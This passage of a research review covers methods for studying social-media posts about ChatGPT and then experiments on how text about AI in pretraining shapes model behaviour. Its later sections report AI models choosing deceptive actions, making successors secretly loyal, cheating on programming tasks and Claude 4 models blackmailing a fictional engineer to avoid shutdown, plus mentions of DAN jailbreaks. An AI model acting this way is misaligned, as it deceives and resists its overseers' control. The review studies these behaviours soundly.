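Most early studies used Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets a program download posts in bulk. Researchers could download about 10 million tweets a month, according to The Japan Times (2023), but in February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free academic access. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, list later prices of $100 a month for 10,000 tweets and $5,000 a month for a million. Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024), in *RIP Twitter API*, counted 33,306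 studies based on Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The annual number of studies had grown by a median of 25% a year, then fell by 13% after the company began to charge. They expect a further decline, because much of the 2024 research probably used tweets collected before the change.

The price of Twitter data also makes older results harder to check. For *Cross-platform social dynamics*, Alipour, Galeazzi and colleagues (2024) collected 2.6 million tweets about ChatGPT but shared only the tweets' ID numbers, in line with Twitter's rules. Looking up the text would cost about $13,000 at $5,000 per million tweets, and deleted tweets would still be missing.

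Researchers can apply to the platforms for access. Among the people Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed, 31 had applied to X, which had accepted nine and refused nine. TikTok had refused ten of 21 applicants and accepted none. The respondents were volunteers, and people who had struggled to get data may have been more likely to take part. Access did not guarantee complete data. One researcher counted 12 videos on a politician's TikTok profile for a single month, but the API returned ten on the first attempt and nine on the second.

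Until 2023, many researchers used Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit. Reddit now grants access to its data case by case, according to *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025). Yüce and colleagues took their education posts from Arctic Shift, an archive similar to Pushshift. *WikiReddit* (2025) used Reddit's own programme for researchers.

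*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) notes that Pushshift's archive may lack posts that Reddit flagged as spam, or that moderators or users removed before the archive copied them. Jailbreak prompts are probably more likely to be missing than harmless posts. The two long-running studies of ChatGPT on Reddit analysed posts, so they left out most replies. *Digital Gatekeepers* counts 36 million posts and 254 million comments across Reddit for January 2023.

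European law may improve access to X. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers public data for studying risks to European society. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures in giving researchers access (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision confirms that platforms may not use prices to restrict research or use contracts to ban scraping, the automated copying of data from web pages. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out, although a board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall (MLex, 2026, *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*).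 A study of misinformation from chatbots should qualify for this access more easily than a study of jokes about them.

### Who posts, and where

Only a small minority of ChatGPT's users tweet about it. Alipour and colleagues found 982,111 accounts that did so between 25 November 2022 and 25 February 2023. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, so even if all those accounts belonged to users, they made up only about 1% of the total.

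The people who post about a topic may not be the people it affects most. Education was the most common specific topic in the tweets that Koonchanok and colleagues analysed, but only 1.1% of all the tweets came from people whose profiles identified them as students, and 2.9% from people in education jobs. The real shares could be higher, because the researchers could not identify an occupation for 40% of the tweets. Still, a chart of sentiment about education based on these tweets may include few students' opinions.

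Platforms also differ in what people discuss. Alipour and colleagues searched for "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" on five of them, ran BERTopic on the English posts, and merged the resulting topics by hand into 14 themes. They also estimated how quickly people joined the discussion, by fitting an S-shaped curve to the number of accounts that had posted at least once:

share of accounts by day *t* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*t* − β)))

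Here α determines how steep the curve is, and β is the day by which half of the accounts had posted, counting from 25 November.

| Platform | Posts | Accounts | A theme that stood out | Half had posted by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2,597,347 | 982,111 | Risks | 54 |
| Facebook | 220,750 | 72,011 | Education | 64 |
| YouTube | 26,676 | 11,433 | Finance | 54 |
| Reddit | 25,278 | 15,403 | Creative writing | 52 |
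| Instagram | 19,119 | 9,584 | Image generation | 65 |

Someone who looked only at Instagram would have thought that public interest in ChatGPT's launch was largely about pictures. Pooling the five platforms would not help much, because 90% of the posts came from Twitter. The effect on jobs was a steady theme on all five.

Some of these differences come from how the researchers collected the data. They got the Facebook and Instagram posts from CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that mainly covered larger public pages and groups. The interest in education on Facebook may therefore reflect news outlets and organisations more than parents talking to their friends. The dates in the last column also depend on when the study ended. The curve counts the accounts that had posted by 25 February as the whole audience. New people kept joining the discussion after that, so the true halfway points were later.

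Alipour and colleagues took posts that linked to a news article and gave each post the tone of the article, based on its share of positive and negative words. A post mocking a gloomy article about cheating would therefore count as gloomy. On this measure, articles about education were slightly negative and those about image generation were positive. Only 31,208 links had both a tone and a theme, or about one for every hundred posts collected. The team also discarded vague topics, including general questions and answers. Studies of ChatGPT's first month on Twitter found many complaints about false answers in that kind of topic.

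The choice of search term also excludes some people. Searching for the word "ChatGPT" finds far more tweets than searching for the hashtag, but it still misses much of the conversation. On one day in September 2022, about 80% of the 375 million tweets in a nearly complete collection were retweets, quotes or replies, according to *Digital Gatekeepers*. Someone who replies "it got my question wrong too" doesn't need to name the chatbot, so neither search would find the complaint.

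### Advertisements, bots and posts written by AI

Spam can make up most of a dataset. Alipour and colleagues first collected about 800,000 Facebook posts, many of which used #chatgpt alongside unrelated popular hashtags such as #cr7, the nickname of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. After they removed posts with a combination of these hashtags that indicated spam, about 200,000 remained. This filter would miss other kinds of spam.

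Researchers' definitions of a bot vary widely. Leiter and colleagues removed accounts that averaged more than one tweet every two hours, which came to 15 accounts in a dataset of about 168,000 users. Koonchanok and colleagues removed the most active 1% of users, a rule that would have removed about 1,700 accounts from Leiter and colleagues' dataset. Neither team knew how many of the accounts it removed were automated, or how many bots it missed. The problem has since grown worse because researchers can't reliably test bot-detection software without recent data from X, as *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) points out.

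Promotion that remains in the data can look like public opinion. One of the seven topics that Heaton and colleagues found in tweets about ChatGPT had the top words "coin", "token", "crypto" and "invest", and it grew sharply towards the end of their study in early March 2023. They suggest that this may show growing interest in cryptocurrency and mention Elon Musk's association with it. A promotional campaign is a simpler explanation, because the tweets they sampled included advertisements for events about trading strategies. The topic's top words also included "exciting", which their sentiment software, VADER, counts as positive, so some of the enthusiasm they measured may have been for cryptocurrency.

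Posts written by AI are harder to remove, because an ordinary person may publish them from an ordinary account. Leiter and colleagues sampled 20 positive tweets and found that ChatGPT had written some of them entirely. Such a tweet may show that the person who posted it was impressed, but its cheerful wording comes from the chatbot.

Estimates of how common AI-written posts are depend on AI detectors. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran a detector on posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share it flagged rose from about 2% to 37% on the blogging site Medium and to 39% on the question-and-answer site Quora, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. ChatGPT did not exist in January 2022, so most of the posts flagged then were probably false alarms. If the false alarm rate stayed the same, about 1% of Reddit posts in October 2024 were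 AI-written, plus any that the detector missed. Site-wide averages can also hide big differences between forums, such as those where people posted manifestos from their "awakened" chatbots.

### How often the labels are wrong

Leiter and colleagues read 40 tweets that their software had labelled positive or negative and judged nine of the labels wrong, mostly because the tweets were neutral. They consider the 22.5% error rate acceptable, partly because errors may cancel out over a large number of tweets.

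Five of the 20 positive labels and four of the 20 negative ones were wrong. If all nine mislabelled tweets were really neutral and the same error rates held for the whole dataset, the share of positive tweets would fall from 30% to 22% and the share of negative ones from 18% to 14%, reducing the gap from 12 points to 8. But the researchers did not check any tweets labelled neutral, which were the majority, so nobody knows how much praise or criticism the software missed. Because they checked only 40 tweets, the true error rate among the positive and negative labels could be anywhere from about 12% to 38%.

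Koonchanok and colleagues tested their software more thoroughly, on 1,000 tweets that they had labelled by hand. They calculated recall, the share of tweets with a given human label that the software labelled the same way. The best classifier, XLM-T, had an average recall of 67.6% across the three labels. VADER, the source of many published figures on ChatGPT, averaged 51%, and random guessing would average about a third.

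Other studies report accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct. Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, combined 195 tests from 20 studies of tweets and found an average accuracy of 80%. They warn that accuracy is misleading when one category is much larger than the others. If 19% of tweets are negative, a program that labels every tweet "not negative" will be 81% accurate.

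Software that labels emotions can be even less accurate. Heaton and colleagues used EmoLex, a list of words associated with eight emotions. In most weeks, it labelled about half of the tweets as expressing trust. When the researchers read some of them, they found that EmoLex did not account for negation, so it could count a tweet calling ChatGPT "not trustworthy" as trust. Human reviewers chose the same emotion as the software for only 29% of the tweets they checked.

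### Disagreement over topics

Topics are less clear-cut than positive and negative, and people often disagree about them too. In the study of education forums by Yüce and colleagues, two people checked the topics of 583 posts and agreed on 43.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.38. The rate of chance agreement follows from rearranging the formula for kappa:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.434 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.09

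If both people had assigned topics at random, in the proportions they actually used, they would have agreed on about 9% of the posts. They agreed far more often than that but still disagreed on more than half. When the researchers merged the topics into five broad groups, agreement rose to 62.3% and kappa to 0.53.

Even these figures may be too high, because both people saw the topic the software had chosen and corrected it where they thought necessary. If both left a doubtful label alone, that counted as agreement. They also differed on which posts were about AI in education. One judged 10% of the sample irrelevant and the other 26%.

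Heaton and colleagues found less agreement between people and software. Their reviewers chose the same topic as the software for 24% of the tweets, compared with the roughly 14% expected from picking one of the seven topics at random.

BERTopic avoids some bad matches by leaving posts out, but the missing posts could change the topic rankings. In the study by Koonchanok and colleagues, it left out about 154,000 tweets, almost half of the total. Education ranked first among the specific topics with 7,994 tweets, and cybersecurity ranked sixth with 5,139. If 2% of the omitted tweets were about cybersecurity and none were about education, cybersecurity would have more tweets than education.

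### Correcting a percentage for errors

Researchers can correct the share of negative posts if they know how often their software makes each kind of mistake. Suppose that it labels 19% of posts negative. It catches 70% of the posts that really are negative, and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If *t* is the true share of negative posts, then

0.19 = 0.70 × *t* + 0.10 × (1 − *t*)

and therefore

*t* = (0.19 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.15

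In a sample of 1,000 posts, 150 would be negative, and the software would find 105 of them. It would also wrongly flag 85 of the other 850, for a total of 190. The measured share of negative posts would be 19% instead of 15%, an error of only four percentage points, but almost half of the posts labelled negative (85 of 190) would be wrongly labelled, which would mislead a researcher who then studied what the "negative" posts were about.

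Koonchanok and colleagues used software that labelled 19% of their tweets negative, but their own check suggests that it found too few negative tweets, so the true share was probably higher. To use invented error rates as an example, if the software caught 60% of negative tweets and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true share would be about 25%. By comparison, random sampling error in a dataset of over 300,000 tweets is only about a seventh of a percentage point.

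Errors also affect trends. With the first set of rates, a real rise of 10 points would be measured as only 6, because the software misses some of the newly negative posts and had already counted others as negative by mistake. Errors can also create a trend when the true share has not changed. If the true share stays at 15% but a wave of sarcastic jokes raises the rate of false alarms from 10% to 15%, the measured share rises from 19% to about 23%. Researchers who test their software only once, on posts from a single month, would not notice the change in its error rate.

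### Comparison with opinion surveys

Surveys include people who never post on social media. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has repeatedly asked representative samples of US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

| Date of survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
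| Summer 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Koonchanok and colleagues found that the share of tweets about ChatGPT that were negative fell from 22% to 14% over roughly the same months.

Both results can be correct. Another Pew survey found that only about a third of American adults had ever used ChatGPT by early 2025, and people who have not tried it have little reason to tweet about it. The tweets are also about ChatGPT, while Pew asks about AI in general, so a marketer may tweet happily about ChatGPT's help with a slogan and still tell a pollster that AI is worrying. Pew also lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, which more than a third did each time. Sentiment software has no such label, so it may class a tweet that says "amazing and terrifying" as positive, negative or neutral.

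In late 2025, 46% of Reddit posts about OpenAI's models were negative, which is close to Pew's 50%, but probably by coincidence. The Reddit figure includes posts by people angry about error messages or the withdrawal of GPT-4o, and someone who mourns a chatbot may be excited about AI. The trends also differ, since negative posts on Reddit increased considerably between late 2022 and late 2025, while concern in Pew's surveys hardly changed after 2023.

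Surveys and posts differ even more on how much people use AI. Posts about education became much rarer in r/ChatGPT between 2023 and 2025, while surveys found that more and more UK students were using AI.

If a sample has too few older people, pollsters can give more weight to the older people who answered. This is much harder with social media, because researchers rarely know users' ages or education. Weighting also cannot recover the views of people who never post if those views differ from the views of people of the same age and education who do.

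### What posts can show that surveys cannot

A survey only measures opinions on the questions it includes, whereas posts can reveal a concern before pollsters think to ask about it. The rise in posts about emotional reliance on ChatGPT did this in 2024. Few questionnaires from the winter of 2022 would have mentioned getting access to ChatGPT, but Alipour and colleagues found a theme of posts about it, including the use of fake phone numbers to get around restrictions in some countries.

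Posts also record people's reasons in their own words. One Twitter user, quoted by Heaton and colleagues, thought people liked ChatGPT because it was "a good bullshitter", and so rather human. A survey that asked whether ChatGPT was accurate would have recorded this complaint without the affection that came with it. Another user joked about always thanking the chatbot so that it might spare them from enslavement later. A reader can see both the joke and the worry behind it, but software might label the post as gratitude.

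These strengths do not depend on a representative sample. A single post can show that a concern exists, and a few dozen can show the forms it takes. Researchers need a representative sample when they estimate how many people share the concern or whether the public has become more worried. Small labelling errors also matter less for detecting a large, sudden change in what people post about than for estimating an exact share, as long as the software makes the same mistakes before and after the change.

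### Better practice

Heaton and colleagues followed five steps, which they had assembled from earlier advice on analysing social media with software:

1. Write down what you expect to find before collecting the data.
2. Plot the results over time instead of relying on one overall figure.
3. Have people label a sample and compare their labels with the software's.
4. Read posts from unusual moments together with the news of the time.
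5. Reflect formally on what worked, what did not, what was surprising and what remains unclear.

The third step revealed serious errors in their own study. Human reviewers agreed with the software on only half of the sentiment labels. They still concluded that Twitter users were less concerned about ChatGPT than talk of a panic suggested. They present their results as a general trajectory, but errors this large could affect the trajectory too. The steps help researchers find errors but don't specify how many are too many.

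The fourth step can also produce explanations supported by very little evidence. The average sentiment score fell from 0.27 to 0.21 in the week of 1 February 2023, when OpenAI launched a paid version of ChatGPT. Heaton and colleagues suggest that the launch may have caused the fall. But they sampled only ten tweets a week, and that week's sample also included complaints about wrong answers and bias.

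Rohde and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a confusion matrix, a table showing, for each human label, how many posts the software put in each category. The test posts must be separate from those used to train the software. Anyone can then calculate the corrected share of negative posts and see whether the software confuses praise with criticism or only with neutral remarks. For a trend, researchers would need a table for each of several dates.

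People agreed more often on the five broad groups than on individual topics, so Yüce and colleagues sensibly based their main interpretation on the groups. Their labellers could have made the check stricter by choosing a topic before seeing the software's answer.

Better labels would not rule out a composition effect. To do that, researchers need to follow the same users. One way is data donation, in which people agree to give researchers their own social media data. Mimizuka and colleagues describe it as an increasingly practical alternative to platforms' APIs. Researchers could also ask donors what they think of ChatGPT and compare the answers with their posts. Recruiting donors is slow, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse, but such a survey can also include people who have never posted about a chatbot.

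## How the posts reach training data and what they may teach models

Researchers who study posts about ChatGPT often get them from the same places as companies that train chatbots. Each post in a model's pretraining data is a very small part of what the model learns about AI assistants. The leading companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how many such posts they use. The best evidence comes from open datasets whose creators describe what they collected and what they removed.

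### From the platform to the dataset

Much of the text in pretraining datasets comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies web pages, including forum posts, and lets anyone download the copies.

Some datasets also take posts directly from the Pushshift archive of Reddit, which held about 652 million posts and 5.6 billion comments by April 2019, according to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020). *Dolma* (2024) describes an open dataset of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which about 80 billion, or just under 3%, come from Reddit through Pushshift. The Reddit data ends in March 2023, so it could include the first DAN prompts, the reaction to Sydney and the protests over Replika, but nothing about GPT-4o or GPT-5.

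Reddit votes have also influenced which other websites models learn from. *The Pile* (2021), an earlier open dataset, includes pages that Reddit users linked to if the posts linking to a page had a combined score of at least 3. Under a rule like this, a popular post can bring a news article about chatbots into the training data even if the post itself is left out.

### Licences, blocks and lawsuits

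Reddit now sells access to its posts. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) describes a licence for Google and counterclaims alleging that Bing, DuckDuckGo and two other search engines lost access on 1 July 2024. Common Crawl's crawler obeys websites' instructions not to crawl them, so its newer copies probably contain little of Reddit. OpenAI made agreements with Reddit and Stack Overflow in May 2024. Programmers now ask very few questions on Stack Overflow, so OpenAI's agreement with the site is valuable mostly for older answers.

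X changed its privacy policy in September 2023 so that it could train AI on public posts, and xAI has used them for its chatbot Grok. In June 2025, X banned outside developers from training AI models on its posts. Other companies' models can still learn from posts that news articles and Reddit users quote, but these are mostly famous posts.

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco in June 2025 over copying without a licence. According to The Decoder, Reddit says Anthropic ignored Reddit's robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers should not visit, and never connected to the system that tells licence holders when a user deletes a post. If that is true, posts could remain in training data after their authors had deleted them. The complaint also cites a 2021 paper in which Anthropic researchers named the subreddits with the best training text, including, according to Fortune (2025), forums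 on gardening, history and relationship advice. The list could not include r/ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2021.

In March 2026, a federal court ruled that copyright law did not override Reddit's state-law claims and sent the case back to state court, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains. Other websites could now try similar claims.

Reddit filed its second lawsuit in October 2025, against the AI search company Perplexity and three firms that help others collect web data. Reddit accuses Perplexity and one of these firms, SerpApi, of taking its posts from Google's search results. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported in August that the case could go ahead. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) objects that such suits help companies restrict access to pages that anyone can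 read. The antitrust counterclaims that Rijo describes seek triple damages from Reddit.

None of this removes copies that people made earlier, so open datasets probably contain more of the discussion from ChatGPT's first months than from 2025. Companies with a licence can get both.

### What the filters remove

Dolma excludes Reddit posts shorter than 400 characters and comments shorter than 500. It also excludes comments with fewer than three votes, posts that their authors had deleted or marked as "over 18", and everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit subreddits. Further filters remove non-English text, toxic language, exact duplicates, and posts containing an email address or phone number.

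The invented student's post about recursion has about 125 characters, so it would fail the first test. So would nearly any tweet, if a dataset applied the same rule to Twitter. Nobody seems to have measured how discussions of ChatGPT fare under such rules, but the rules suggest the following:

| Discussion | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes and screenshots from the first weeks | Mostly lost | The picture is missing and the text is short |
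| Complaints about outages | Mostly lost | Short |
| Teachers' accounts of misconduct cases | Mostly kept | Long and popular |
| Stories about therapy or a lost companion | Mostly kept | Long, unless marked "over 18" |
| Erotic role-play with Replika | Mostly lost | Sexual content |
| DAN prompts | Partly kept | Each reworded version counts as a new text, but some contain abuse |
| Manifestos by "awakened" chatbots | Partly kept | Long, and the minimum number of votes applies only to comments |

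A model trained on the result would learn from a gloomier and more dramatic version of the discussion than Reddit users saw, because people need more words to describe a crisis than to share a funny poem.

Training on Dolma would also expose a model to less disagreement. Dolma's creators tested several ways of arranging Reddit threads and got the best results by treating every post and comment as a separate document. If someone posts a chatbot's claim to be alive and the top reply explains that the chatbot is making this up, the post and the reply are separated, and the reply is removed if it has fewer than 500 characters.

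Other companies may filter differently. A company that pays for Reddit's data might keep short replies because they teach a chatbot how people talk.

### Writing about chatbots and writing as one

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted how often "as an AI language model", a phrase that many posts about ChatGPT mock, occurs in training data. It does not occur in the Pile. It occurs about 730 times in a later version of Dolma, or 0.28 times per billion tokens. It occurs about 1,700 times in the example dialogues that developers used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant, although that dataset is roughly 4,000 times smaller than Dolma.

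Before training on those dialogues, OLMo 2 could write about chatbots but rarely wrote as one. In Šekrst's tests, 29% of its texts referred to an AI in the third person. It wrote in the first person as an AI in only 765 texts, and 74% of those continued a story about a chatbot. The ratio of first-person to third-person statements was about thirty times as high in the finished assistant.

This fits a theory that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) attributes to Marks and colleagues, in which a model learns many characters during pretraining and later training selects and refines one as the assistant. If the theory is right, posts about ChatGPT could affect which characters are available and what they are like, even though the posts don't teach the model to speak as an assistant. But the OLMo 2 model tested had only about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger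 models may learn more from the same text.

### An experiment with good and bad AI characters

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI changes how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI. Each model first learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then from 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a stage known as midtraining. The four main versions were:

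- **Ordinary.** The web text was left as it was.
- **Filtered.** A list of terms flagged documents about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the researchers replaced them with other documents.
- **Bad AI.** They added documents in which an AI chooses a harmful or deceptive action, amounting to about 1% of the text.
- **Good AI.** They added the same amount of text in which an AI considers such an action and decides against it.

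Language models wrote the added documents in the style of news articles, research papers, science fiction and so on.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had written documents to match 2,671 of the questions, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

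They then gave all versions the same post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant, using example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action. The last two columns are for finished assistants that had been told to be helpful, honest and harmless. "Late" means the documents came only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end, and made up half of that extra text.

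| Version | Matched questions | Textbook questions | Matched, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad AI | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good AI | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Bad AI, late | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Good AI, late | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

The "bad AI" model's 51% is about the same as the 50% expected from picking at random. The late version is much better evidence that training on documents about bad AI can make a model choose bad actions. The good documents had a large effect whenever they appeared in training, including on the textbook questions.

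Surprisingly, the model trained on text about bad AI throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has a clear representation of it. The model that was given this text only late did not benefit. A dark post about AI could therefore have opposite effects depending on when a model is trained on it.

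The changes were also fairly narrow. Good documents hardly affected broad personality traits such as extraversion, and fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice still made all the models give extreme answers to unrelated questions. Stories, including a set of classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a kind AI companion, worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers think too much of the text in such stories is about plot and scenery. Reddit posts could have a similar problem, since they are often more about the user than the chatbot.

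Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost. They also tested the models with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may differ from what it would do in actual use.

### Attempts to repeat it in larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, used the documents of Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The study trained one copy on 230,000 good documents, another on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to solve mathematics and programming problems, with no safety training.

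On the original questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copy with good documents and the copy with bad ones mostly did equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On a test of concern for human well-being, the copy with bad documents did better than the copy with good ones. In tasks where the models acted on their own, such as programming problems that they could solve only by cheating, the three were about equal overall. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI going wrong may make the subject more noticeable to a model, which then learns good behaviour more easily.

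Anthropic got better results with different documents. In its earlier tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the models' safety training had not covered such situations, so they fell back on expectations about AI learned in pretraining, probably from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a similar scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained models on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs, none aimed at the blackmail test. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and improvements from such documents lasted through further training.

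Anthropic blamed the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" in a post on X quoted by Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The experiments are weaker evidence for that claim, because good stories could reduce blackmail whatever its cause. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the stories about evil AI.

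*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that a small amount of later training can undo such effects. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about a dispatcher of trading ships who follows a charter of fair principles. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter when asked about it, so asking a chatbot about its values is a poor way to find out how it will act.

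The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues on its blog that pretraining is only "a minority influence" on how well aligned a model is, and that post-training matters much more. The experiments are compatible with that. Text about AI seems to matter most in situations where later training does not settle how the model should behave, as in the blackmail test. Old Reddit posts probably make little difference where a company trains a chatbot directly, for example on how to answer questions about its own feelings.

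### What nobody has tested

These experiments varied documents that researchers had written or chosen. None tested the effect of adding or removing real posts about ChatGPT. The filtered model of Tice and colleagues comes closest, because the text removed from its training data was real. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, from military robots to machine learning. The main pretraining text also came from web pages that Common Crawl had copied before 2023, so it could include only about a month of discussion of ChatGPT.

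*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also used real web documents and identified those that strongly activated features linked to bad behaviour in language models. This is only a correlation, because the study did not test whether adding or removing the documents would change a model. That test would have taken too much computing time.

The amounts also differ greatly. If the 137,154 r/ChatGPT posts that Dai and colleagues studied average 150 words, they contain about 27 million tokens, or one in 110,000 tokens of a dataset the size of Dolma. Tice and colleagues' documents made up one in 100. Comments and other forums would increase the share, but probably not a thousandfold.

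The posts also differ in tone from the test documents, which were about AIs that deceive people or seize power. Most posts about ChatGPT concern homework, error messages and subscriptions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a warning by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that models may behave worse once they think of themselves as superhuman, because people write much more negatively about superhuman AI. If so, ordinary posts about a fallible chatbot might have a milder influence than writing about superhuman AI.

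An experiment to close the gap could work like this:

1. Take a model whose training data ends before ChatGPT's launch and make several copies.
2. Train one copy on real posts about ChatGPT and another on posts about smartphones with similar lengths and votes. Give further copies only complaints, only jailbreak prompts or only claims that chatbots are conscious.
3. Repeat this with different amounts, from the natural share up to 1% of the text, and with and without passages that a chatbot wrote.
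4. Give every copy the same post-training, and run each version several times to see how much results vary by chance.
5. Test behaviour that the posts describe, such as claiming to have feelings, playing DAN, flattering users or admitting mistakes, in long conversations and practical tasks as well as multiple-choice questions.

Tice and colleagues estimate that one of their models costs about $35,000 to train from scratch, and adding posts only at the end of training would be far cheaper. Getting the posts might be harder, since the most interesting ones date from after Reddit and X restricted access.

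Even the direction of some effects is difficult to guess. A model that reads thousands of complaints about ChatGPT refusing harmless requests could learn that people dislike these refusals, or that AI assistants typically refuse such requests.
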